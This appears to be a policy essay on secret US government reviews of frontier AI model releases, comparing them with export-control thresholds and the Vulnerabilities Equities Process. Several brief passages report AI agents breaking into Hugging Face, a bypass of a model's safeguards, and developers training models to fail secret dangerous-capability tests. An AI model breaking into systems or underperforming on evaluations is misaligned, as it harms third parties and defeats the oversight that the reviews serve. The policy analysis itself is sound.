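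Of these proposals, release by default would change the most. Currently, a developer that hears nothing by day 30 has to guess whether it may release its model, and a company that has seen what happened to Fable 5 will probably wait. Under De Mooy's rule, the developer could release the model unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it and stated its basis. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power.

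Officials could run out of time on a model that really is dangerous. De Mooy's rule allows for this, since the government can still act if it has a legal power to use, as it did in June. The rule does less to ensure that officials explain their reasons. Unless it required more, they could cite only "national security," and the letter that shut down Fable 5 gave little other reason. Officials should at least have to name the ability that worries them and say what would end the restriction.

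Yearly statistics would take little effort to produce and reveal very little to an attacker, but they would come too late to help anyone plan around a particular model. Protect Democracy argues that information about a model soon goes stale because developers release a new one every few weeks or months. Prompt notice of each restriction would be more useful. It could expose an unannounced model, but the notice could leave out the model's name until the developer announces it.

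De Mooy also wants consequences for officials who don't report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if they kept failing to report, the scheme would lapse until Congress renewed it. But Congress never passed the scheme, so it would have to become law before it could lapse this way.

Exporters can appeal within the Commerce Department, but export-control law shields most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review. De Mooy therefore overstates companies' rights by calling an explanation and an appeal the minimum in every other regulated field, including export controls. The limit on court review is the gap that matters most to Anthropic, because the government used export controls against Fable 5.

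The NSA's role is a separate problem because its director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as third parties, while cleared officials still make the final decision. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The research centres have an advantage over most auditors because they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on money from the Defense Department, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

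### Export controls: public thresholds, secret methods

The government has long published technical thresholds for sensitive exports while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy gives encryption and computer chips as examples. A company that sells encryption can look up the key length above which stricter rules apply (56 bits for the most common type).

The rule for chips shows how exact such a threshold can be. In October 2023 the Commerce Department set a limit of 4,800 on a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. Anyone with the data sheet can do this calculation without learning how US intelligence agencies judge what China could do with the chip.

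The drawback of public thresholds is that companies can design products that fall just below them, so the government has to keep updating them. In 2022, an earlier version of the same rule set a limit that depended partly on how quickly chips could exchange data with each other. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which was almost the same as the A100 but exchanged data slowly enough to be legal. The department closed the gap a year later.

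An AI developer could do the same. De Mooy suggests a public threshold for the computing power used in training, which a developer knows before it starts. Such a threshold measures danger badly, because developers can split up a training run or improve a model afterwards with little extra computing. De Mooy would therefore use it only to decide which models get a closer look, alongside tests of dangerous abilities and checks for important changes made after training. This seems right to me, because developers would know from the public threshold when to expect a review, and what happens next would depend on the classified tests. A harmless model above the threshold would be delayed by a month at most.

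### Software flaws: a public charter, secret decisions

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the NSA already helps to run, is an even closer match. When a US agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, the government uses this process to decide whether to tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017.

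Although the flaws themselves stay secret, the charter names the agencies on the board that decides, with the NSA as secretariat. It sets deadlines, such as five business days for agencies to say whether a flaw affects their interests. It also lists what the board must weigh, including how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and what would happen to relations with companies and allies if the secret came out. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can contest the result.

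De Mooy wants roughly this arrangement for AI models, and the board's subject is just as sensitive. The board discusses working methods of breaking into computers, while a framework for reviewing AI models need not describe any. If the government could publish the board's rules without obvious harm, it should be able to publish most of the rules for reviewing AI models.

But the government disclosed this process slowly and incompletely. The process had existed for years before the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for its rules in 2014. The group got a redacted copy in 2015, and the full charter came out two years later. The charter called for annual reports with at least an unclassified summary, but the government first published figures only in early 2025, after Congress had required them. It reported telling makers about 39 flaws in 2023, 10 of which the board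 had considered before, but not how many flaws it had kept secret. Yearly statistics on AI reviews could be just as incomplete unless a law specified which figures to publish, including how many models the government had restricted.

### Secret tests and secret rules

According to The Next Web, the best argument for keeping the framework private is that publishing it would show sophisticated adversaries what officials check and what they miss. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House has defended keeping parts of the evaluation secret because tests related to national security could contain classified information. In the October refusal, officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

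The argument for secrecy is convincing for the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, then release it without a review. A hostile government that read them might learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, and so roughly where American systems are weak. The partners' names are sensitive too, though officials could publish categories and ranges instead.

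The administration could also argue that developers, who join voluntarily and hand over their most valuable property, may cooperate less if they expect every disagreement to become public.

More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, have signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework anyway. The signatories include Americans for Prosperity, on the right, and Public Citizen, on the left. They argue that secrecy protects the biggest laboratories, because only companies that have read the rules can prepare for them. Critics usually reply to the administration that it can keep the tests secret and still publish the rules, such as who conducts a review, how long it lasts and how to appeal.

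This reply is strong, partly because the companies best able to cheat on a review, those with covered models, already have the framework. The people who don't have it are mostly smaller developers, customers, members of Congress and allied governments. Foreign spies would like to see it too, but they gain little from knowing that a review takes 30 days, and they can test the released models themselves to learn which abilities pass review.

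The reply works less well for the threshold, because a precise description of the ability that triggers a review comes close to describing the test. The government could publish a broad version, such as "can turn flaws in widely used software into working attacks without expert help", and keep the passing score secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detail than that about their own models.

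It also works less well for a new problem like the one in June. Officials have good reason not to describe a way around the safeguards while it still works. But they could have disclosed that the problem was a bypass and that the restriction would end once Anthropic had fixed it. Anthropic published the fact that it was a bypass within hours, and there is no sign that this helped anyone attack the model.

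RUSI contrasts the US arrangement with the EU's, where a published law, the AI Act, sets out when the AI Office can demand information from a developer or evaluate its model. Developers can therefore read the rules before deciding what to do, although they are wary of giving access to a body that can also fine them.

Protect Democracy's other complaint is about safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. But researchers working on the problem still can't find out whether the government's review looks for this kind of behaviour. De Mooy reports that soon after the June order, the administration told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's July results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 became public, so the instruction either had exceptions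 or did not last.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and should not expect people to assume it is acting in good faith. The rules will outlast this administration, so even supporters who might disagree have reason to ask whether they would be happy for the other party to decide in private which companies get the best AI first.

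### A government request in Model H's notice

The developer of Model H can't publish the government's rules, but it can disclose how they affect its own customers. Suppose that on 15 March 2027 the Commerce Department asks it to suspend some partners and postpone the public release. It could add this to its access notice:

> On 15 March 2027 the Commerce Department asked us to suspend access for 12 of the security firms that use Model H, and to postpone general release. We agreed, although the law did not require us to. Our agreement ends on 14 April 2027. If the department wants the limits to last longer, we will publish the legal power it uses or explain why we have agreed again. The department told us its reason and asked us not to repeat it, but we can say that it concerns how some users might get round our safeguards. We expect to fix this in April. Our own reasons for restricting Model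 H have not changed.

The sentence about the reason is worth copying even if a company can publish nothing else, because readers can then tell whether the government gave the company no reason or gave one that the company agreed not to repeat. If OpenAI had said which was true of GPT-5.6, readers would have known whether to put their questions to the company or to the White House.

The hospital learns that the estimate of July to September may slip because of a decision outside the company. It also learns that it can expect to hear more on 14 April.

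A developer might receive an order that forbids it to reveal even this much. Some internet companies prepare for secret demands by publishing a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received none, which they stop publishing if it becomes untrue. A developer could similarly state in each quarterly update that no government has asked it to admit or exclude anyone. If the statement disappeared, readers would infer that a government had done so. American courts have hardly tested whether this is legal, and a company under pressure might keep publishing the statement anyway. The practice would work better if every developer started now, while most can still truthfully make the statement.
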